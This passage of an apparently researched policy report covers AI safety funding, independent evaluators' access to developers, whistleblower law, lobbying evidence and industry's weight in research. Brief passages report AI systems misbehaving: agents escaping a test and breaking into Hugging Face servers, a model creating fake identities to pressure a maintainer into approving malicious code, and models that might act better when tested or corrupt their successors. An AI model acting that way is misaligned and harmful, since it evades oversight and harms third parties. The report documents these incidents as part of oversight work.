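| Epoch AI | Accepts it for contract work | States no ban | Invests partly in AI and chip shares |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it from frontier developers | Refuses them | Publishes Transformer, which Coefficient mainly funds |
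| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Not compared here | Had no published policy in March 2026 | Not compared here |

METR has the strictest funding rules of the groups that work closely with developers, and it has tightened them over time. Its founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' staff, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that a frontier developer's employee makes or directs.

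The ban leaves some indirect routes open. It covers employees but does not mention investors, and METR has received money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. METR also takes money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects will benefit from donations by Anthropic's staff. A rule about who directs a gift is hard to apply once a fund manager has mixed many people's money and chosen the recipient.

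Bass goes much too far in saying that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and its published list of supporters, though incomplete, does not include Coefficient or Good Ventures. But free use of the models is a valuable benefit that a developer could withdraw.

Epoch AI accepts company money and relies on disclosure and editorial control. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and before taking on a project it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. This is easier to defend for a group that collects data and takes no position on policy than for one that judges whether a model is safe. Epoch's shares in AI and chip companies are more awkward, because their value could rise or fall with the companies whose progress it measures. Groups concerned with present harms often avoid company money. Longterm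 Wiki, a reference site with machine-generated pages, quotes the AI Now Institute as saying that it has refused corporate donations since 2022.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it. Yet Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. If every developer had to pay into a pool, no single company could punish an evaluator by cutting its fee, but the industry as a whole could still influence the pool.

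### The case for taking the money

Refusing AI wealth would cost the safety field a lot of money. At the offer price, the pledges by Anthropic, its staff and its founders are worth about $248 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would gain about $2.5 billion a year, more than all the main funders expect to give in 2026. Capital expenditure by the four largest technology companies is now about 420 times total safety giving. The new money could lower that ratio to about 170, which is still large, provided that donors honour their pledges, Anthropic's shares keep their value and enough of the money goes to safety.

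The donors also disagree. Moskovitz wants the whole industry to slow down, Tallinn has supported campaigners for a pause, and Anthropic's founders are still building frontier models. A group that one of them turns down can try another. Still, Transformer argues that PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares, because donors who work in the industry may prefer research that does not hold their employer back. This forecast is reasonable, but nobody can check it yet because most of the staff cannot yet give away most of their shares.

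A respected evaluator can raise some money from outside the AI industry. METR, for example, lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Smaller or more radical groups may find this harder, because governments and large foundations are less likely to pay for a campaign to halt an industry.

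### What would show that the money buys influence?

Grant records could be a good test of whether funders steer advocates. A researcher could take everyone who applied to a funder, rate how strongly each applicant's published work called for binding limits on developers, and compare success rates among groups of similar size and quality. This would require the rejected applications, which funders rarely release.

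A funder that consistently turns down protest groups may be protecting its financial interests, or it may sincerely doubt that protest works. Financial interest would become the more likely explanation if a funder with a stake in Anthropic supported harsh critics of OpenAI but refused equally harsh and equally capable critics of Anthropic.

Testing for self-censorship would require drafts, interviews with former staff, or reports on the same company from before and after a large donation. To test for a shared outlook, a developer could give the same evidence to two evaluators, one from the safety community and one from another field, such as aviation safety, and publish both verdicts.

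Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons, so the argument that funding makes safety advocates dependent still rests on known relationships and a few disputed decisions. Anthropic's staff should be able to donate much more from spring 2027. A record of what safety groups say about the company before then would let researchers check whether their criticism changes once the donations arrive.

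## What can outsiders see of the companies' systems, and who is free to speak?

AI developers decide how much outsiders see of their systems, and they can usually withdraw access later. As a result, developers know much more than the people who must judge them, an imbalance called information asymmetry. Money alone cannot remove it, because even a rich safety group needs the company's permission to look inside its systems.

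In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding firm evidence before regulating can favour the industry. When California's governor vetoed an AI bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But developers hold much of the evidence about their models' risks, and they may not want to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

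### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can find | Who grants it, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Harmful answers, bias, ways round the safeguards | The developer, which can close a tester's account |
| A finished model before release | Dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking | The developer, usually by voluntary agreement |
| Model internals | Signs that a model recognises a test or hides what it knows | The developer, or anyone if it has published the model |
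| Internal documents and staff | Weak monitoring, or public claims that don't match private ones | The developer, often with a right to redact |
| Models in training and internal use | Problems that arise long before release | The developer, so far mostly in pilots |

Testing a finished model can miss serious problems. The safety lab Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the gravest risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. For instance, a model with the wrong goals might try to corrupt its successor. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can sometimes detect this if they can examine the model's internal workings.

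Other risks depend on the company's own procedures. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nobody could have found these weaknesses by using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

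### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, risks could grow faster than outsiders can study them.

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR still received more access than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

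METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that an index combining many test results rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

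Because that range is so wide, readers need the rest of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the missing material in general terms, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

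Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The public can examine test scores consistent with almost no acceleration, but it has to trust METR about much of the evidence that the pace had doubled.

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was compatible with that estimate but did not show how close it was to two.

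The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's review may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic could have reached it alone.

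Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The result would have given outsiders a rare measure of a developer's own safety work.

### What evaluators agree to in return for access

METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes an earlier pilot with four companies, shows how this dependence can shape an evaluator's work. METR offered each company a "silent exit" from the pilot and set a high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR attributed such choices partly to the need for good relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

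This is better evidence of self-censorship than anything known about donors' influence, because it comes from the evaluator itself. METR refuses money from AI companies, but a company can still threaten to end its access. Even so, it has published harsh findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence.

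In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The objection is sound, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But METR can publish a finding that embarrasses the company, which most outsiders cannot do.

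OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. The programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo, METR, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the pilot programme did not meet Altman's promise.

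The table compares some of these arrangements with those of the UK AI Security Institute.

| Evaluator | Scale | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews | METR decides its conclusions, Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Models in training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo can describe the limits on its work |
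| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Findings for both the company and the public |
| UK AI Security Institute | A permanent government body | Models before and after release | The institute publishes selected results |

An evaluator's right to describe the limits on its work has already proved useful. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research secured this right in its agreement with OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise set out in advance what its staff would assess and under what conditions.

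OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give software companies this time, so the request is reasonable if it comes with a deadline.

Because the UK institute is publicly funded, developers cannot cut its budget, but it relies on voluntary agreements and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Its tests can still produce uncomfortable results. Bot Mutiny reports that during one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

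### Can staff and critics speak freely?

Employees know things that no outside test would reveal, but developers have sometimes made it costly for them to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

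Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI removed the clause, released most former staff from it and promised not to take back their shares. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. Because of these agreements, the silence of former employees before mid-2024 is poor evidence that they had no concerns.

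Staff still have to keep company secrets, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unclear the limits can be. The company fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said it had allowed her to do for recruiting.

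OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company has not described the violations in detail, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. This could discourage other employees, since they do not know which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead chose METR for the November pilot, though on tighter terms than Altman had promised.

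Critics outside the companies have faced legal demands. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

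OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding critics who had sided with Musk, and noted that Encode had filed a brief in the case. That is a fair question for Encode, given its brief, and for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken money from Musk. But Kwon's account does not explain well why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." Answering a subpoena costs a small nonprofit a far larger share of its budget than sending one costs OpenAI.

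### What whistleblower laws protect

A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of grave safety incidents, and only reports made to state or federal authorities or to particular people inside the company. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

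These conditions leave large gaps. An engineer worried about a chatbot's effect on children would probably have to rely on older, more general employment law. So would someone who took concerns to METR or a journalist, because neither is a protected recipient. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but employees may not trust it.

European Union (EU) whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. They also cover contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. Neither the EU's system nor California's has much of a record yet. California's attorney general does not have to publish the first annual summary of whistleblower reports until 2027.

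### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Developers have good security reasons to keep some information private. Instructions for bypassing a safeguard could help criminals, and an evaluator that stores company secrets becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. They also tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Such attacks are a better reason to make evaluators work on company premises, as OpenAI's pilot does, than to deny them access.

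Trade secrets are harder to assess. Anthropic says information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. A rival could use a recipe for more efficient training, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down should not want that recipe published. But a rival would learn little that is useful from the rough share of computing power that Anthropic devotes to safety. Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. Anthropic made its redactions shortly before its record flotation. There is no evidence that the flotation influenced the redactions, but investors and the public had to take the company's word.

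OpenAI has since released data on how well its models have predicted text over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. The release suggests at least some measures of progress are safe to publish, although a company may find it easier to share figures that make its technology look good.

Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what the others publish. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators too, so a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

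A regulator who could read both the redacted and full versions of a document could judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only the company's image. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. The report would inform lawmakers, but they would need technical staff to interpret it and strict rules to prevent leaks.

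### Making access a legal duty

So far, evaluators in the United States have gained access mainly through companies' promises. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some evaluators have since gained real access, including METR's team at Anthropic, but Apollo has complained about OpenAI.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand access to the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Access will achieve little if the Commission cannot hire people who know what to look for.

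Legal protection for testers has made less progress. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to sue or ban people who test their public models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter in support. Some developers offer this protection to people who report security flaws, but often not to those who research bias or harmful answers. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from copyright law, partly because it thought the main obstacle to such research was the companies' control over their platforms.

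Several governments now require developers to report some incidents. California gives them 15 days to tell state officials about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state defines these incidents mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the rule may not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that incident itself and asked METR to investigate. A company would have to tell California's officials about a more serious incident even if it preferred to keep quiet, but the officials' annual public summary, due from 2027, will not name the companies involved.

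## Does having more resources usually bring more political influence?

The richer side in a policy dispute usually has an advantage, but a smaller one than the gap in money suggests. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that the side that spent more on lobbying in Washington won 52% of the time. Money helped more when the richer side only had to prevent a change. Other research suggests that business does better when few voters are paying attention.

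### Why business should have the advantage

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few companies can often out-organise millions of people. If a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 250 million adults $40 each, the public would gain twice as much as the companies would lose. Each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, but hardly anyone would give up a day to campaign for $40, especially as they would get the money whether or not they helped.

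AI policy fits this pattern fairly well, since it affects a handful of developers and a very large public. But Olson recognised that a group can overcome the problem if one member cares enough to pay for everybody. Coefficient Giving does roughly that for AI safety, so safety advocates are better organised than the basic theory would predict.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. An industry therefore tends to acquire regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* quotes this phrase and argues for relying on existing general law instead, such as liability for harm. That would avoid rules that developers had helped to write, but it would also leave them most of the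 freedom they have now.

Stigler's theory explains only some of what the companies do. A developer that wanted to keep out rivals would ask for licences or expensive compulsory tests, but Leading the Future campaigns for few binding rules. Its support for a federal law that overrides state laws fits the theory better, since a weak federal law could protect developers from stricter state rules.

Companies can also influence governments without lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom pointed out that officials cannot order businesses to invest but need them to, because a slump reduces employment and tax revenue and loses officials votes. Officials therefore hesitate to pass rules that might discourage investment. By this reasoning, the roughly $740 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 gives them influence that does not appear in lobbying records.

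How much influence a company's resources give it depends on the rule. A company can avoid one state's electricity charges by building its next data centre elsewhere, but it cannot avoid a rule on every model sold in that state without giving up its customers there. Its threat to leave is also weaker once it has built a data centre in the state.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business has the most influence when the public is paying little attention. Culpepper studied rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, a technical subject that most voters ignored. Politicians gained little by learning the details, so they deferred to managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Managers had less control over debates about executive pay, an issue that angered voters.

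### How much could a tenfold advantage matter?

Economists often treat a political fight as a contest in which spending improves a side's chances without guaranteeing a win. In the standard formula, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, a side that spends x against an opponent's y wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the result. If r is 0, each side wins half the time whatever it spends. If r is 1, a side that spends ten times as much as its opponent wins 91% of the time. Its chance of winning falls to 76% at r = 0.5 and to 64% at r = 0.25.

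These figures are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured r for AI policy. The same tenfold advantage could be nearly decisive or fairly modest, depending on how quickly the returns to extra money diminish. The formula also includes only what each side spends on the particular fight, so it excludes a company's spending on data centres.

### What happened in 98 lobbying fights

Baumgartner and colleagues studied ordinary lobbying instead of famous scandals. They drew organisations from US lobbying disclosure reports, giving the busiest a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, which they followed for about four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a side, and compared the sides' resources.

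After four years, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. The side with more campaign contributions won 47% of the time. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

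One reason the link is so weak is that when a well-funded group pushed for a change, others with a stake usually organised to stop it. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources between the sides. Rich and poor groups also worked together. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on phone calls paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups to represent it publicly, but they still lost.

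The 19 lopsided issues suggest that money is better at preventing policy change than at causing it. Richer defenders of existing policy kept it in six cases out of seven. Richer challengers got a change in five out of twelve, about the same proportion as in the whole sample.

These are very small numbers, but in a statistical model of the full sample, money helped both sides at first. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources relative to opponents raised a defender's chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%, and a challenger's chance of getting at least a modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the benefit was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

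Support from the president made a bigger difference than resources did. When the administration pushed for a change, the predicted chance that existing policy would survive for two years fell from 88% to 29%. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug companies had more resources than their opponents, and Congress dropped the measure the companies disliked. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

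Business can still have power despite the near-even results. Past lobbying has shaped the laws that defenders protect, so a company can benefit from old victories without winning new ones. Some issues never come up, and a Cato Institute review highlights the study's finding that the problems of the poor were missing from Congress's agenda. Money can also weaken an ally's effort without changing a vote. One lobbyist told the researchers about a politician who voted as the lobbyist wished but wouldn't lead the fight, because the politician hoped to raise money from business, especially the high-tech industry.

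The contest formula can account for the advantage of existing policy. Suppose that defenders of existing policy win 60% of the time when both sides spend the same, roughly how often policy stayed unchanged in the sample. Multiplying the defender's term in the formula by 1.5 produces that result. The table shows the chance of winning for a side that spends ten times as much as its opponent.

| Value of r | Neither side has a head start | Richer side defends existing policy | Richer side seeks change |
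|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 94% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 83% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 73% | 54% |

If r is as low as 0.25, defending existing policy is worth almost as much as the tenfold advantage in spending.

### Whose wishes does policy follow?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared the influence of ordinary citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from US opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against it.

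The views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. In a model that included all three, the coefficient for middle-income citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, close to no influence. The coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56. When middle-income and affluent citizens were both evenly divided, a proposal had a 16% chance of adoption if five interest groups strongly opposed it and a 47% chance if interest groups strongly supported it.

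Some newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Proposals that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only middle-income people favoured, so the affluent did have some advantage in getting new policies adopted.

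Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's statistical method on artificial data in which middle-income citizens had a little over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the method wrongly estimated that middle-income citizens had almost no influence. Gilens and Page replied that the artificial data did not match their own.

The two income groups also tend to rank proposals in the same order, even when their levels of support differ. Enns concluded in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy therefore ends up about where it would if officials followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting the policy you want is different from influencing it. This distinction is sound and follows from Dahl's definition of power.

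For AI, the result on interest groups matters more than the one on affluent citizens, and these criticisms do little to weaken it. But the effect is small. Interest groups' positions alone explained 2.8% of the variation in outcomes, and all three factors together explained 7.4%. These figures are close to the lobbying study's figure of under 5%, so the two studies' findings differ less than their reputations suggest.

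Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers another way to reconcile these findings, which is that the positions of a few leading groups matter while the total spending on each side cancels out. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found no link between a side's success and the number of its members on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies, and Gilens and Page built their own measure largely from that list.

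Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on each issue. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. Safety advocates might therefore gain more by persuading established organisations to join them than by increasing the budget of one campaign.

Campaign money is probably not the main reason affluent citizens have more political influence. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* reports a similar bias in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, where elections generally cost much less. Persson and Sundell (2024), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compared views on about 3,000 policies across more countries. The rich got their way more in some countries than others, but PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* notes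 that campaign finance rules, inequality, union membership and turnout did not explain why. Limits on super PACs might therefore reduce the influence of wealth less than reformers hope.

### What to expect in AI policy

Where there are few binding rules on AI, developers win if no new law passes. To pass one in most US legislatures, safety advocates have to attract attention, find a sponsor, get a bill through two chambers and avoid a veto. Delay is also more damaging in AI than in most fields, because a developer can release several generations of models in four years while the law stays the same.

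Once a law has passed, its opponents are the ones who have to change policy. Companies that want Congress to override California's AI law now face the obstacles to policy change that usually protect them. If existing policy is as hard to change as the lobbying study found, an override should be difficult to achieve even with a large advantage in money.

A failed bill is weak evidence that a cause is hopeless. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, 27 of the 40 policy changes were significant, and many followed years of lobbying. AI developers and safety advocates therefore both have reason to keep spending after a defeat.

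The sides in a particular fight are also likely to be more evenly matched than their total resources suggest, since both camps have super PACs. Broad coalitions may help advocates too. In the sample, business won nine of its eleven disputes with labour unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

If Culpepper is right, public attention should shrink the industry's advantage, but the evidence from these studies is mixed. Policy was not significantly more likely to change on prominent issues than on obscure ones, though this comparison doesn't measure how often business won on each. Gilens and Page found that interest groups had substantial influence even on issues important enough for pollsters to ask about. However, an issue can appear in a poll without many voters being willing to punish a politician over it.

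A better test would follow one AI law from bill to enforcement. If resources bring more influence when fewer people are watching, developers should get less of what they want while voters and journalists are following the bill, and more when officials later settle technical details, such as which tests a model must pass.

### How far does the tobacco comparison go?

The tobacco industry shows that a rich industry can delay regulation for decades and still eventually lose. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009. In the meantime, the companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on the danger. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release internal documents, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

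AI policy has the same imbalance between a few companies with a lot to lose and a public with scattered interests. Like the tobacco companies, AI developers know things about their products that outsiders do not. But unlike the tobacco companies, which publicly denied the main danger for decades, some AI developers themselves warn that AI could cause human extinction. Lindblom's argument applies more strongly to AI than to tobacco because more officials believe that national security depends on it.

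The evidence of harm also differs, because researchers could count smokers' deaths but have no such count for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Advocates who hope to repeat the tobacco lawsuits therefore have a better chance with cases about present harms than with cases about catastrophic risk.

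## Does industry's weight in research decide which risks are studied?

Companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, which gives them a lot of influence over what other researchers can study. The evidence that companies also decide which risks get studied is weaker. Universities publish most AI papers and neglect many of the same risks. The clearest difference is that companies publish more about errors that make a product unreliable, and less about misinformation and medical uses.

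### Industry's share of AI research

Companies overtook universities as AI research came to need more computing power. They made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, their image-recognition models averaged 29 times the size of academic ones. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Nur Ahmed helped compile these figures for the journal Science in 2023. According to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said many academics had abandoned lines of research because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete.

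Industry still dominates model building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, and universities made one. The developers of 80 of the models did not release their training code, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce those models.

Universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. The count of six must exclude some joint work with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the 100.

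Some of the fall may come from companies publishing less. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a general drop in published AI research between 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons. A company's small share of papers could therefore mean that it does little research or that it doesn't publish its results.

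The papers companies do publish are widely cited. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading US universities. From January 2020 to March 2025, the companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) but received about 120,000 citations, compared with the universities' 79,000. An earlier analysis, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), reports that AI papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as others. Some of these papers may be cited often because they describe widely used products, so citations are an imperfect measure of influence over the research agenda.

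Industry also remains the main employer of new researchers. Of the people who earned computing PhDs at US universities in 2025 and whose jobs are known, about 62% went to industry and 32% to academia, according to the Computing Research Association. In a fixed group of departments, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then recovered. These figures cover all of computing, so they do not show whether the share of AI specialists joining companies has changed since 2020.

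### Do industry ties bias academics?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argues that the money improves a company's image, influences individual scientists' research plans and helps the company find sympathetic academics. It also examines computer science faculty at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). According to Casper and colleagues, the large majority of those examined had at some point received funding or an award from a big technology company, or had worked for one.

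A tie to industry does not prove bias. Counting everyone who has ever had one gives a summer job ten years ago the same weight as a grant that funds a whole laboratory today. Companies may also choose academics who already work on topics of interest to the company, in which case the money did not create the academics' interest. To test whether grants change what people study, a researcher could compare recipients' topics before and after a company grant with those of similar applicants who were turned down.

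Timnit Gebru's career includes evidence for both sides. In 2018, while working at Microsoft, she published a study with the academic Joy Buolamwini that found racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems, including Microsoft's. In 2020, she left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute is more direct evidence of corporate pressure than any count of grants, but it is a single case.

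### Which risks do researchers neglect?

In 2024, Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped the technical safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 relevant papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. Three approaches had few or no papers and, in their view, offered companies little incentive to do more:

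- multi-agent safety, which studies what can go wrong when many AI systems interact
- safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe from the start
- "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it

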